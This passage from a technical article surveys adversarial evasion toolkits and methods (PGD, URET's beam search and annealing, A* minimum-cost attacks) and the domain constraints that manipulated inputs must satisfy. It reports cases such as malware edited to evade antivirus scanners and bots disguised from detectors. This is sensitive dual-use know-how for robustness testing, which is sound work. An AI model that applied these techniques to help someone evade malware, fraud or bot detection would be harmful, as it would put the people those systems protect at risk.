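# General-purpose evasion attack toolkits: generating manipulated inputs under domain constraints

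## Evasion attacks and why image methods do not carry over to other data

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine learning model, without altering the model itself, so that the model gives a wrong output. The input might be a photograph, a loan application, a program file or an hour of readings from a glucose sensor. Researchers first studied these attacks on image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can change the predicted label. Models that work on tables, text and files have the same weakness, and several software toolkits now generate manipulated inputs so that developers can test a model before an attacker does. Most of the underlying methods were developed for images, though, and rely on properties that few other kinds of data share.

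Evasion and poisoning attacks happen at different times. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* defines evasion as changing a model's behaviour by modifying its input, and poisoning as controlling the model by modifying its training data. An attacker could poison a spam filter by adding misleading messages to its training set, perhaps months before the filter goes into service, or evade it by rewriting a message that the filter is about to score.

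The formal goal is short. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, the paper that introduced IBM's toolkit of that name, write F for the model, x for the input and T for a function that makes a small change. An untargeted attack succeeds when

F(T(x)) ≠ F(x)

and a targeted attack succeeds when the model's top-ranked class after the change is one that the attacker chose in advance. For images, T usually just adds something to the pixels:

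T(x) = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is a small limit on its size, as measured by the Lp norm ‖δ‖ₚ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and L0 counts how many entries changed.

In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) define a successful attack as one where the model's output differs from the true label. Eykholt and colleagues instead compare the output with the model's output on the original input. The two definitions agree when the model was right about the original input. When it was wrong, Eykholt and colleagues' definition counts a change that corrects the model as a successful attack.

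How an attacker looks for T depends on how much of the model the attacker can see. Dyrmishi and colleagues define white-box access as full access to the model's architecture, parameters and training data. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and grey-box access covers the cases in between. A black-box attacker has two main options. One is to send queries and adjust the input after each reply, using the model's scores or, if those aren't available, only the final label. The other is to build a surrogate model, attack that with full access, and try the result on the real target. Eykholt and colleagues mention a case in which a copycat of Proofpoint's email classifier was used to write a spam message that the real system let through.

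### How an image attack finds its perturbation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to find δ with white-box access. It starts at the original image, or at a random point close by, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Backpropagation, the same calculation that trains a neural network, then gives the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel, which amounts to a direction in which to nudge each one. PGD moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Then it projects: any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the allowed band. In the L∞ version, one round is

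xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇L(F(xₖ), y))]

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Take a pixel with the value 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε at 0.03 and α at 0.01. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, three rounds bring the pixel to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53. No single pixel moves far, but thousands of them move in whichever direction hurts the model most, and that is often enough to flip the label. (The loss climbs here, so "descent" may look like a misnomer. Raising the loss is the same as descending its negative, and a targeted attack really does descend, on the loss for the chosen label.)

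The significance of a successful attack depends on ε. The sample code in PyPI's *Foolbox*, the Python package index page for a popular attack library, runs L∞ PGD at eight values of ε between 0 and 1. At 0.03, a pixel can shift by about 8 of its 255 brightness levels. At 1, the attack can turn the input into any possible image, so a tester learns nothing from its success.

PGD works only under three conditions. The gradient must be computable from the model's output back to whatever the attacker edits. Every input value must be a number that can change by a small amount, such as 0.01. The resulting combination of values must also be a valid input, which is nearly automatic for pictures because any grid of in-range pixel values is an image.

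### From object to feature vector

None of these assumptions is safe for a malware detector. The attacker holds a program file, called the object, which is the raw input before any processing. A feature extractor turns the file into a feature vector, a list of numbers that might contain the file's length, a code for its type, and a 1 or a 0 for each software library that the file could import. The model receives only this list and predicts whether the file is malware or harmless. A photograph and its feature vector are almost the same thing, since both are arrays of pixel values, but a program file is very different from its feature vector. PGD can change the vector, but it cannot translate those changes back into a program file.

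An image-style attack gets stuck at the feature extractor, the step that turns a file into the model's input, because that step has no usable gradient. A neural network has a gradient because its layers are differentiable. But whether a file imports a particular library is a yes-or-no feature, so a small edit to the file either flips it or leaves it unchanged. The attack can therefore produce a feature vector that fools the model, but not the file itself. Athalye and colleagues' workaround, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, uses a smooth substitute for the extractor when calculating the gradient. Eykholt and colleagues object that the substitute has to closely resemble the real extractor and that the method tolerates only slight errors in the gradient.

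An attacker can sometimes work backwards from a fooling feature vector to a file. Grosse and colleagues did roughly this for malware, using features that each recorded whether one identifiable thing, such as an imported library, was present. Their attack only changed 0s to 1s, so it added capabilities to the program and never removed one that the program needed. This works as long as the features are easy to interpret and independent of each other. Otherwise, there may be no file that matches the vector. For example, an attack might switch on a new import but leave the file length unchanged, although adding the import would have made the file longer.

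A feature vector that corresponds to no real object poses little threat, because attackers normally submit files, not lists of numbers. Such vectors are also poor training data for defenders. Eykholt and colleagues tried adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs, with feature vectors from an image-based attack. They then tested the model on manipulated objects that were valid and still worked. Accuracy on these objects rose from 19% to 29%, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92% to 82%. The gain was not worth the loss, particularly because the defended model still misclassified about seven in ten manipulated objects.

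Mixed data types are a problem even when the attacker can edit the feature vector directly. A row in a bank's table may hold an income, an age, an employment status and a free-text job title. Categories usually reach the model in one-hot form, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0s for the rest. A small gradient step can turn this into about 0.97 of "employed" and 0.03 of "unemployed", which matches no real applicant. The Lp norm also stops being a useful measure of change. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes the L0 norm by just 1, the smallest possible change, but makes the applicant a different risk. A lender that then rejects the application has made no mistake, so the attack has not exposed a weakness.

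The same example shows why a manipulated input must keep its meaning or function. A disguised malicious program has to run and do its damage. A forged loan record has to add up. If one column is total debt and two others are the mortgage debt and card debt that make it up, an attack cannot change only one of the three. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, find that perturbations under the standard norms frequently break the structure of tables, and that some evaluations still count the invalid results.

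Tests on text show how much this can matter. PyPI's *TextAttack*, which documents a library of attacks on models that process language, describes a re-examination of two leading attacks that swap words for synonyms. The swaps often changed the meaning of the sentence, and 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. When the library's maintainers tightened the rules until people judged that the meaning survived, the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal) fell by more than 70 percentage points, so most of the apparent vulnerability had come from sentences that broke the tighter rules.

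Valid manipulated inputs are still common enough to be a concern. Eykholt and colleagues edited malicious programs to evade an open-source malware detector while keeping the programs working. They then uploaded the results to VirusTotal, which scans files with more than 60 antivirus products. This was a black-box transfer attack because they had not tuned the files against those products. The edits carried over to many of the products, but not all. The average detection rate dropped from 82% to 58%, and the weakest scanner caught only 6% of the disguised programs. The best one caught 91%, about the same as the best result on the originals.

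### Six toolkits compared

A general-purpose toolkit has to handle all of this for data its developers have never seen. Six toolkits come up most often, and they differ greatly in how much of this they try to handle.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation, is the broadest of these toolkits. Its documentation lists support for images, tables, audio and video, and includes poisoning, extraction and privacy attacks alongside evasion. It contains both white-box and black-box attacks. Foolbox and CleverHans are narrower. Both originated in image classification and work with models in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main frameworks for neural networks. The Foolbox page on PyPI describes gradient-based attacks and attacks that need only the model's final decision. Its sample code sets one lower and one upper bound for the entire input,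 which works for pixels but does not suit a table with ages in one column and incomes in the next. The CleverHans tutorials apply PGD and a simpler gradient attack to two standard sets of small images, according to the documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

TextAttack handles only text, but it can attack any model that takes a string and returns an output that the library can score. It splits an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that picks among them. Microsoft's Counterfit provides a single command line for ART, TextAttack and AugLy (a library that alters images and other media), and contains few attacks of its own. It sorts the available attacks by whether the target takes text, images or tables.

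In URET, short for Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (for Evasion), the user lists the permitted transformations of an object or feature vector, and the toolkit searches for a sequence of them that changes the model's prediction. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients, although its usual way of scoring a candidate works best when those outputs include probabilities. PyPI's *Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (for Evasion)* lists ready-made transformations for numbers, categories and strings, an example for program files, and an interface for adding other data types. Users can also write rules that tie one field to another, and the toolkit enforces them during the search.

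| Toolkit | Inputs | Model access | Custom constraints | Latest release or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video | White-box and black-box | None in 2023, according to URET's authors | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| Foolbox | Numerical arrays, mainly images | White-box and black-box | Value range and perturbation size only | 3.3.4, March 2024 |
| CleverHans | Numerical arrays, mainly images | White-box in its tutorials | None in its README | 4.0.0; last code April 2024 |
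| TextAttack | Text | White-box and black-box | Yes, for text | 0.3.11, August 2026 |
| Counterfit | Text, images, tables | White-box and black-box | None in 2023, according to URET's authors | 1.1.0; last code October 2023 |
| URET | Tables, text, files, user-defined types | Black-box | Yes, including links between fields | 0.1, its only release |

The column on constraints needs some care. In 2023, Eykholt and colleagues published their own table comparing their toolkit, URET, with its rivals on features they had picked. Of the six toolkits here, it covers only Counterfit and URET; the other entries are research code, mostly for malware. It marks tabular data as unsupported in Counterfit, yet Microsoft lists a credit fraud model among Counterfit's tabular targets, with a dozen or so attacks to run on it. The two sources may define "tabular" differently, since the table's caption uses it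 to mean a mixture of categories, true-or-false values, integers and decimals. The paper also states that neither ART nor TextAttack supports custom input constraints. This is too strong for TextAttack, since its PyPI page points to a walkthrough for building one. However, TextAttack does not model separate fields that depend on each other, and those dependencies are what matter for a medical or financial record.

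TextAttack is the only one of the six toolkits with a confirmed release in 2026. ART has the next most recent release, version 1.20.1 of July 2025. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, still listed that version as the newest in June 2026 and showed nearly 28,000 downloads in the preceding month. Version 1.20.0 added support for recent object detection models and dropped two old frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in every version of ART up to 1.20.1. Loading a maliciously crafted model file in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning pipelines, can execute an attacker's code.

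The other toolkits show little recent activity. Foolbox 3.3.4 was still the latest version in December 2026, more than two and a half years after its release. Ecosyste.ms checked CleverHans in September 2025 and dated its last code change to April 2024. When it checked Counterfit in March 2025, it found no code changes after October 2023. Attack algorithms remain usable after two years, but the software around them becomes outdated. Foolbox's developers list PyTorch 1.10.1 as the version they test with, and CleverHans's developers list PyTorch 1.7, so a tester with a current model should expect to make some repairs first.

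URET is still at version 0.1, and its public release omits some of what the paper describes. Eykholt and colleagues say in their software appendix that they withheld one method for choosing edits, and the data for the malware and domain-name experiments, for proprietary reasons, so outsiders can rerun only the mortgage experiment. The toolkit still accepts new data types and new rules, and it is the only one of the six with documented support for both on inputs other than text.

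## Searching for a sequence of permitted changes

URET treats an attack as a search for a path through a graph. Each possible input is a vertex, and each permitted edit is an edge from one vertex to another. In Eykholt and colleagues' example, the attack starts at the domain label lfjx (the part of a domain name before the ending). Substituting a letter gives lfjz or lajx, inserting one gives lkfjx, and deleting one gives a three-letter label. The attack succeeds when it reaches an input that changes the model's prediction.

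The full graph is too large to build. Domain labels can be up to 63 characters long, which gives more than 10⁹⁸ vertices, so URET creates a vertex only when the search reaches it. URET edits the object itself and then runs the feature extractor forwards, so it doesn't need the gradient that PGD needs.

The user describes the attack in a configuration file. For domain names, the file contains one string transformer, which can insert, substitute or delete an alphanumeric character. The file limits the attack to three edits, and deletions can remove at most half of the original string. The user also writes a short function that sets the domain ending aside during the search, since that part must not change. For a table, the user would list one transformer per editable column and could add functions that tie one column to another. The rest of the file sets up what Eykholt and colleagues call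 the explorer, which has three parts: a function that scores each vertex, a method for ranking the edges that lead out of it, and a search algorithm that selects which vertices to continue from. The explorer stops as soon as the prediction changes. If it runs out of edits or time first, it returns the best-scoring input it has found.

### Scoring a candidate

Most candidates don't fool the model, so the search needs a way to recognise a promising failure. URET's usual score is the classifier loss:

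score(z) = L(F(z), y)

Here z is the candidate, y is the model's prediction on the original input, and L is normally the cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the model gives y a probability of p. Suppose the model gives the original name a 0.90 probability of being machine-generated, a loss of 0.11. An edit that lowers this probability to 0.60 doesn't change the label, but it raises the loss to 0.51, which makes it a useful candidate for further edits. An edit that lowers the probability only to 0.89 has a loss of 0.12, and the search will probably drop it. If the model returns only a label, every candidate scores the same until one succeeds, so the scores can't guide the search. As with PGD, a targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen label instead.

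In the paper, a higher score is better. But according to the toolkit's PyPI page, URET minimises the score, and the score of an untargeted attack is the loss itself. Taken literally, this would steer the search towards inputs that make the model more confident of its original answer. Anyone who writes a custom scoring function should check the sign in the code.

The alternative score measures the distance to a target feature vector:

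score(z) = −D(E(z), f)

E is the feature extractor, f is the target vector and D is a distance. The tester runs an existing attack such as PGD on the feature vector to get an f that changes the model's prediction. URET then searches for a real object whose features are close to f. The minus sign makes closer candidates score higher. The search doesn't have to reach f exactly, because it still stops at the first candidate that changes the prediction.

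### Four ways to rank the edits

URET has four ranking methods, which differ mainly in how many model calls they make before choosing an edit.

Brute force tries every possible edit on the current input, runs each result through the model and ranks the edits by their actual scores. This ranking is exact but requires one model call per edit. Random ranking picks edits without scoring them, which makes it the fastest method and usually the least successful. Eykholt and colleagues use it as a baseline.

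A lookup table is meant to keep most of brute force's accuracy with less computation. Before the attack, URET applies every possible edit to each of a few hundred training inputs and records how much each edit changes the score. It averages the results for each type of edit and looks up those averages during the attack. The table's weakness is that it doesn't account for differences between inputs. For example, if lengthening a loan changes the score only for older applicants, the table will give that edit the same middling rating for everyone.

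The learned ranker is a neural network that predicts which edits to the current input will help the attack. Eykholt and colleagues train it with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the network estimates the reward from an action, including rewards that arrive only after later actions. An edit that achieves nothing alone can therefore rank highly if it makes a later edit effective. Training is difficult because deep Q-learning normally handles 2 to 16 possible actions, while a short domain name has hundreds.

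They solve this by applying a random sequence of edits to each training input and treating the result as the network's goal. At each training step, the next edit comes from this sequence, the network's current choice or a random draw, with a growing share coming from the network as training goes on. They call the sequence "ideal", but their description doesn't require the goal to fool the model. This ranker is the method missing from the public release.

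### Beam search and its cost

Beam search works in rounds, keeping only the best few candidates after each one. The number it keeps is the beam width, and the number of rounds is the depth, which is also the maximum number of edits an input can receive. Beam search works with all four ranking methods.

A brute-force search has 324 single-character edits to try on a four-character label. With 26 letters and 10 digits available, each character has 35 possible replacements, which makes 140 substitutions. A new character can go in any of five places, which makes 180 insertions, and there are 4 deletions. A few of these edits give the same string, since inserting an l before or after an existing l makes no difference. In general, a label with n characters has 72n + 36 possible edits.

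Eykholt and colleagues used a beam width of 3 and a depth of 3. The first round takes 324 model calls, and the search keeps the best three candidates. If all three came from insertions, they now have five characters and 396 possible edits each, so the second round takes 1,188 calls. If the next three also came from insertions, they have six characters and 468 possible edits each, so the third round takes 1,404 calls, bringing the total to 2,916 for one domain name. Following every three-edit sequence would take about 48 million calls, so the beam makes the search practical. Many searches also stop early. If one of the first 324 edits changes the prediction, the search needs no more than 324 calls.

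Because of this saving, beam search can miss changes that work only in combination. Suppose a model changes its answer only when two particular fields change together, and neither change has any effect alone. The candidates with just one of these changes will score poorly in the first round, so beam search may discard them before it can combine the changes. Brute-force ranking doesn't help, because it evaluates only the next edit.

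A wider beam should reduce this risk, but some evidence suggests that the width rarely matters. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, tried widths of 1, 10 and 100 on models that detect payment fraud and Twitter bots. The success rates were the same to the nearest percentage point, while the running time grew in proportion to the width. But their attacker could change only three fields of a payment record, and they deliberately avoided fields that depend on one another. In a medical record, where one change may be valid only alongside another, a narrow beam could do worse.

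### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing takes a different approach to dead ends: it sometimes accepts a change for the worse. In URET's version, the search applies a random number of random edits, scores the result and decides whether to continue from there. It always keeps an improvement. A worse result has some chance of surviving, and this chance shrinks as a setting called the temperature falls. The usual rule is

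P(accept) = exp(−Δ/T)

where Δ is how much worse the new candidate is and T is the temperature. With Δ at 0.05, the chance of acceptance is 61% when T is 0.1 and under 1% when T is 0.01. The search therefore wanders at first and becomes fussier later.

For simulated annealing, URET's user sets a time limit for each input instead of a beam width. The method works only with random ranking. According to URET's PyPI page, it can exceed the limit because it first searches for suitable settings. Eykholt and colleagues also mention overruns in their appendix on reproducing the results. They estimate that regenerating the mortgage attacks takes 2.5 to 3 hours with annealing, 1.5 to 2 hours with brute force and 25 minutes with random ranking.

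The choice between the two searches depends partly on whether edits or model calls are more limited. *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques* (Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, 2026) compared them on five types of phishing detector. Beam search needed about three edits per page and around 100 calls to the detector, while annealing made more edits but needed only 8 to 11 calls. When the researchers capped the calls at 36, beam search still lowered the average phishing score to about 0.4, just under the 0.5 needed to change the label but well short of their target of 0.1. An attacker who might attract attention by querying someone else's service could well prefer annealing.

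However, Lo Re and colleagues started annealing at a temperature of 75, with a cooling rate of 0.95 and at most 30 iterations. If the temperature fell by 5% at each iteration, it would still have been about 16 at the end. The phishing score lies between 0 and 1, so even then the worst possible step would have had a 94% chance of acceptance. With those settings, annealing is close to making random edits until something works. This fits their finding that annealing used the available edits almost equally often. Their results may reflect how easily random edits fool these detectors more than how well annealing works.

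### Tests on mortgages and domain names

Eykholt and colleagues tested all of these combinations on two tasks. The first used 2018 data from the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, covering 5,683 institutions. Five models predicted from 13 features whether a lender would approve an application. The attack could edit seven of these features, all categorical, and used 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected applications. According to the slides from their conference talk, each model had classified all of its applications correctly before the attack. A model with 69% accuracy on the full test data therefore started at 100% on these applications, and every successful attack caused a new error. Beam search used a width of 5 and a depth of 2.

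The second task was to detect domain names that malware generates in bulk to find its control server. A small neural network classified names from 20 numerical features with 93% accuracy. The attack used 1,000 generated names and 1,000 ordinary ones. The slides give 10,000 names and 97% accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Annealing had one second per input in both tasks. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which each method changed the prediction; the four middle columns are all beam search.

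| Target | Random | Lookup table | Learned ranker | Brute force | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage: decision tree | 38% | 89% | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Mortgage: gradient boosting | 14% | 26% | 52% | 58% | 57% |
| Mortgage: logistic regression | 34% | 69% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Mortgage: random forest | 27% | 70% | 86% | 100% | 75% |
| Mortgage: neural network | 36% | 94% | 71% | 100% | 97% |
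| Domain names: classifier loss | 23% | 45% | 70% | 85% | 62% |
| Domain names: PGD target | 27% | 50% | 43% | 56% | 26% |

Brute force did best among the beam searches in every row. It reached 100% on three of the mortgage models, usually with a single edit. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was the hardest to fool, at 58%. It was also the most accurate of the five models, at 95%, so robustness did not require giving up accuracy on this task.

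The lookup table's result of only 69% on logistic regression is more surprising. In that model, a given change of category shifts the underlying score by the same amount whatever the other fields contain, so a table of averages should work well. One possible reason is that the table mixes approved and rejected applications. An edit that makes rejection more likely raises the loss for an application the model had approved and lowers it for one it had rejected, so the two effects partly cancel out when averaged.

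The learned ranker was meant to save time, but it was slower than brute force on the decision tree, gradient boosting and logistic regression, because running the ranker took longer than querying these fast models. It was faster on the random forest, where it took 0.04 seconds per application against 1.46 for brute force, and, by a smaller margin, on the neural network. A tester should probably start with brute force and look for a faster method only if the target model is slow.

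Annealing's column can't be compared directly with the others, because on mortgages it could make three edits and beam search only two. The seven editable fields have between two and eight possible values each, which gives 22 variants of an application with one edit, 185 with two and 750 with three. Annealing could therefore reach 957 variants and beam search 207. Annealing's lead on the decision tree, 97% against 92%, may come entirely from the extra edit.

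The time limit distorts the comparison in the other direction. Brute force took 1.46 seconds per application on the random forest, mostly to try those 22 single edits, or roughly 65 milliseconds per model call. At that speed, annealing could test only about 15 candidates in one second, which probably explains why it succeeded only 75% of the time on a model that brute force fooled every time. Under a fixed time limit, a slow model can look robust just because the attack runs out of time. On fast models, annealing can run longer than it needs to. It used its full second on every input, even on logistic regression, where brute force finished in 0.007 seconds.

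The mortgage task also seems to have hardly needed a search. Beam search could make up to 132 model calls per application, while checking every variant within two edits would take only 207. The seven fields have only 5,376 combinations of values in total. At the speeds in the paper, testing them all on the gradient boosting model would have taken seconds per application and shown whether any attack could succeed on the surviving 42%. Some of those applications may have a successful three-edit attack that neither search found.

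The mortgage results measure how sensitive each model is to the editable fields, which were age, race, gender, loan duration, loan limit, type of credit score and underwriter. They don't show what a dishonest applicant could achieve. An applicant may be able to ask for a longer loan, but usually can't choose which credit score the lender consults, and lying about age is unlikely to work if the lender checks documents. The sensitivity matters even if nobody attacks the model, because a lender has a discrimination problem if changing only race or gender reverses a decision. But Eykholt and colleagues report success by model and not by field, so readers can't tell how many reversals came from changing race or gender and how many from changing other fields, such as loan duration.

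Domain names are a more realistic test because malware writers can choose the characters. Brute force succeeded on 85% of names with an average of 1.24 edits, in about a third of a second each. Random ranking succeeded on only 23%, so the model was not fooled by just any edit. The learned ranker succeeded on 70%, but this probably overstates how well it would do on new names. Eykholt and colleagues trained it on every name in the test set, and the attacked names appear to come from that same set.

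### Why PGD targets made the attack weaker

Eykholt and colleagues repeated the domain-name attack with the distance score. They first ran PGD on the 20 features of each name, allowing each feature to change by up to 30% of its maximum value, and then used URET to look for real names whose features changed in the same direction. Brute force's success rate fell from 85% to 56% with the same model, names and permitted edits.

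Eykholt and colleagues point out that some of the targets probably match no real name, because all 20 features come from the same string. In a name made only of letters, for example, the shares of vowels and consonants must add up to one, yet PGD can raise both. The number of hyphens is also a feature, but the string transformer inserts only letters and digits, so the search can't add hyphens to match a target.

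Even a reachable target can be a poor guide, because the search now rewards resemblance to the target rather than progress towards an error. Cosine similarity, the measure used, adds to the problem because it compares the directions of two changes and ignores their size. For example, if the target is to raise two features by 1 each, a candidate that raises both by 0.1 gets the maximum similarity of 1.00, while one that raises the first by 1 and the second by 0.5 gets only 0.95. The second candidate ends up much closer to the target and may well be more likely to fool the model.

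The attack also became far slower, taking 22.8 seconds per name instead of 0.36. Longer searches can't fully explain this, since a search that runs for all three rounds makes at most about nine times as many calls as one that stops after the first. The way the software calculates the distance may explain the rest. The learned ranker had its best result here, at least in speed, taking 0.6 seconds per name and succeeding on 43% of them.

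The best result with PGD targets was well below the best without them. Annealing fell the most, from 62% to 26%, while random ranking and the lookup table each improved by a few points. If the model returns probabilities, a tester therefore has little reason to use PGD targets.

Eykholt and colleagues also used URET to edit the feature vector directly instead of the string. They chose 13 features that seemed likely to correspond to possible changes in a name, limited each to a 30% change and allowed the length only to increase. Brute force succeeded on 65% of names, compared with 85% when editing the actual string, so under these limits the feature-level test made the model look safer than it was.

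### When a search can guarantee the cheapest attack

A failed beam search doesn't prove that no attack exists, and a successful one may use more edits than necessary. For some models, an earlier method from *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) can resolve both uncertainties. It also represents inputs as vertices and edits as edges, but gives each edge a cost. An attack's cost is the sum along its path, and the method looks for the lowest-cost path to a misclassification. That path's cost directly measures robustness, because no attacker limited to those edits can fool the model at a lower cost.

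They find this path with A\*, a standard route-planning algorithm. For each candidate, A\* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, then continues from the candidate with the lowest total. If the estimate is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first successful attack that A\* selects is guaranteed to have the lowest cost.

Kulynych and colleagues get an admissible estimate from geometry. For a linear model, f(x) = w · x + b, which changes its answer at f(x) = 0, the distance from x to the decision boundary is

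h(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*

where ‖w‖\* is the dual of the norm that measures cost. When cost is the L1 distance, ‖w‖\* is simply the largest weight in absolute value. The formula ignores the rules about which edits are possible and measures a straight line to the boundary. A real attack has to follow the edges of the graph, and by the triangle inequality its path can't be shorter than the straight line. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high.

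Suppose that a bot account has f(x) = 1.2, the largest weight is 0.5 and each edit costs 2. The estimated cost of evasion from the original account is at least 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, so one edit can't be enough. One edit lowers f to 0.7, for an estimated total of 2 + 1.4 = 3.4. Another lowers it only to 1.1, for an estimated total of 2 + 2.2 = 4.2. A\* therefore continues from the first edited account. If a second edit there crosses the boundary, the attack costs 4, and A\* can ignore the other account because any attack through it would cost at least 4.2.

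The guarantee holds only if the cost of each edit is the distance between the feature vectors before and after it, under some norm that may weight features differently, and the estimate is the exact distance to the boundary or a proven lower bound on it. Both the exact distance and a lower bound are easy to compute for a linear model whose weights the tester knows. For some non-linear models, formal verification tools can supply a bound, but they need much more computation. The guarantee also covers only the edits in the graph, so if the tester has left out a low-cost edit, a real attacker may still evade the model at a lower cost than the search found.

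There are two ways to relax these conditions. Multiplying the estimate by a factor ε greater than 1 speeds up the search and still guarantees an attack whose cost is at most ε times the minimum. Uniform-cost search drops the estimate and explores candidates in order of cost. It works with any positive costs and any model, and it finds the lowest-cost attack if it has time to finish.

Kulynych and colleagues tested these methods on a logistic regression model that detects Twitter bots with 88% accuracy. They attacked 41 accounts that the model had labelled as bots. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make the model label a bot as human, and 3.9 were enough to make it at least 75% confident in that label. A\* examined up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search. Setting ε to 5 made the search about a thousand times faster, and every attack that only had to change the label still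 had the minimum cost. This minimum was up to 26 times higher than the straight-line distance to the boundary, the standard measure of robustness for images, because the straight line passes through accounts that can't exist.

Costs can also be measured in money. At the time, online services charged about $2 for a ghost-written tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. Kulynych and colleagues limited the attacker to buying these and ran uniform-cost search. An attack existed for 70% of the bots, at an average minimum cost of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60. For the other 30%, no combination of purchases in the graph would have worked. This result is much more useful than a failed beam search, which could miss a combination that works.

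The method can handle categories, although Eykholt and colleagues object that norms suit them badly and that the method is therefore limited to numbers and true-or-false fields. In the Twitter study, A\* handled numerical features that had been sorted into buckets and coded as categories, as well as the list of apps that each account used. A norm does leave little freedom to give one change of category more weight than another within the same field, but this restricts only the A\* guarantee, since uniform-cost search accepts any positive weights. By default, URET counts every edit as one step, whether it changes a letter or an employer, though Eykholt and colleagues say that a user could add a cost-based score.

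The guarantee doesn't hold when the tester can't see inside the model, as when Kulynych and colleagues disguised web traffic from a classifier that identifies which sites people visit. They used the classifier's confidence to guide the search and kept only the best candidate at each step, which is beam search with a width of one. This succeeded on all 577 recordings, adding an average of 12 dummy packets to about 1,750. Twelve is an upper limit on the average number needed, since a better search might have succeeded with fewer.

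The cost of the attacks such a search finds ranges from the minimum to far above it. On the Twitter bots, the one-candidate search always found the lowest-cost way to change the label. Kireev and colleagues later compared a similar method, which picks the edit with the largest gain in confidence per unit of cost, with uniform-cost search on a wider range of models. The median attack had the minimum cost and the average was 1.8 times the minimum, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum, so a tester who relied on the quick search would have overestimated the cost of fooling the model on those inputs by the same factor.

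## Stating what counts as a valid input

An attack can only obey the rules that someone has written down. If nobody has specified that a borrower's open accounts are part of their total accounts, an attack may produce a borrower with 12 open accounts out of 9, and the tester will count it as a success. A domain constraint is a rule that every valid input in a field obeys. The main kinds are:

| Kind of rule | Example | Input that breaks it |
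|---|---|---|
| Data type | The number of accounts is a whole number | 3.4 accounts |
| Range | Age lies between 0 and 120 | An age of 130 |
| One-hot category | Exactly one card type has the value 1 | 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard |
| Equality or inequality between fields | Open accounts don't exceed total accounts | 12 open accounts out of 9 |
| Change over time | A water tank fills no faster than its pumps allow | A level that jumps from 20% to 80% in a second |
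| Preserved function | A disguised malicious program still does its damage | A program that crashes when it starts |

A tester can check types, ranges and categories one field at a time. Dyrmishi and colleagues call these rules structural constraints. The tester needs the whole record to check rules that relate fields to each other, and earlier readings to check rules about how values change. Checking that a program still works usually means running it.

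Even the one-hot rule depends on how the analyst prepared the table. AURORA, Silva and colleagues' tool for testing tabular models, treats a categorical feature as invalid if any entry is not 0 or 1, if several entries are active, or if none is. The last check can reject a genuine record. Analysts sometimes leave out one of a feature's columns because the others imply it, and zeros in all the remaining columns then represent the omitted option. An attack that erases the category produces the same zeros, so AURORA rejects both.

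Loans show why checks on single fields aren't enough. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, studied records from Lending Club, a US lender, in which four fields obey the formula

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Here I is the monthly instalment, L the amount borrowed, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)^36 is about 1.4308 and the instalment is about 332.14. If an attack changes the loan to 9,000 and leaves the instalment alone, every field still passes its own check, but the record is invalid because the correct instalment is now 298.93. Payments of 332.14 would clear the smaller loan in 32 months instead of 36.

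### Valid records that the attacker can't produce

A record can obey every rule and still be one the attacker can't create. A spotless ten-year credit history is possible, for example, but a borrower can't get one by editing the credit bureau's files. Testers express this limit with a mutability mask, a list of the features the attacker can change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a borrower can influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term, but not credit-bureau records or the lender's internal data.

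The mask can greatly change the number of usable attacks. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network on a dataset of online card payments. When they kept the categories valid, the attack produced an average of 94 valid records that changed the model's prediction. When they also froze the features they considered beyond a fraudster's control, the average fell to 4. A tester who checked only validity would have overstated the number of usable attacks about twentyfold.

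The loan record shows how a mask and a rule can conflict. A borrower can ask for 9,000 instead of 10,000 but can't choose the instalment, so the mask should freeze the instalment. But under the formula, the instalment must change whenever the loan does. A field that the attacker can't edit may therefore still have to change. Zeng and colleagues apply the mask to the attack's own step and then recalculate the instalment. Rejecting every finished record in which a frozen field had changed would have ruled out almost any change to the size of the loan.

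### A language for rules

Simonetto and colleagues wanted one attack that would work on loans, network traffic, programs and web addresses, so they designed a small language in which users could state the rules for each. Its grammar has two lines:

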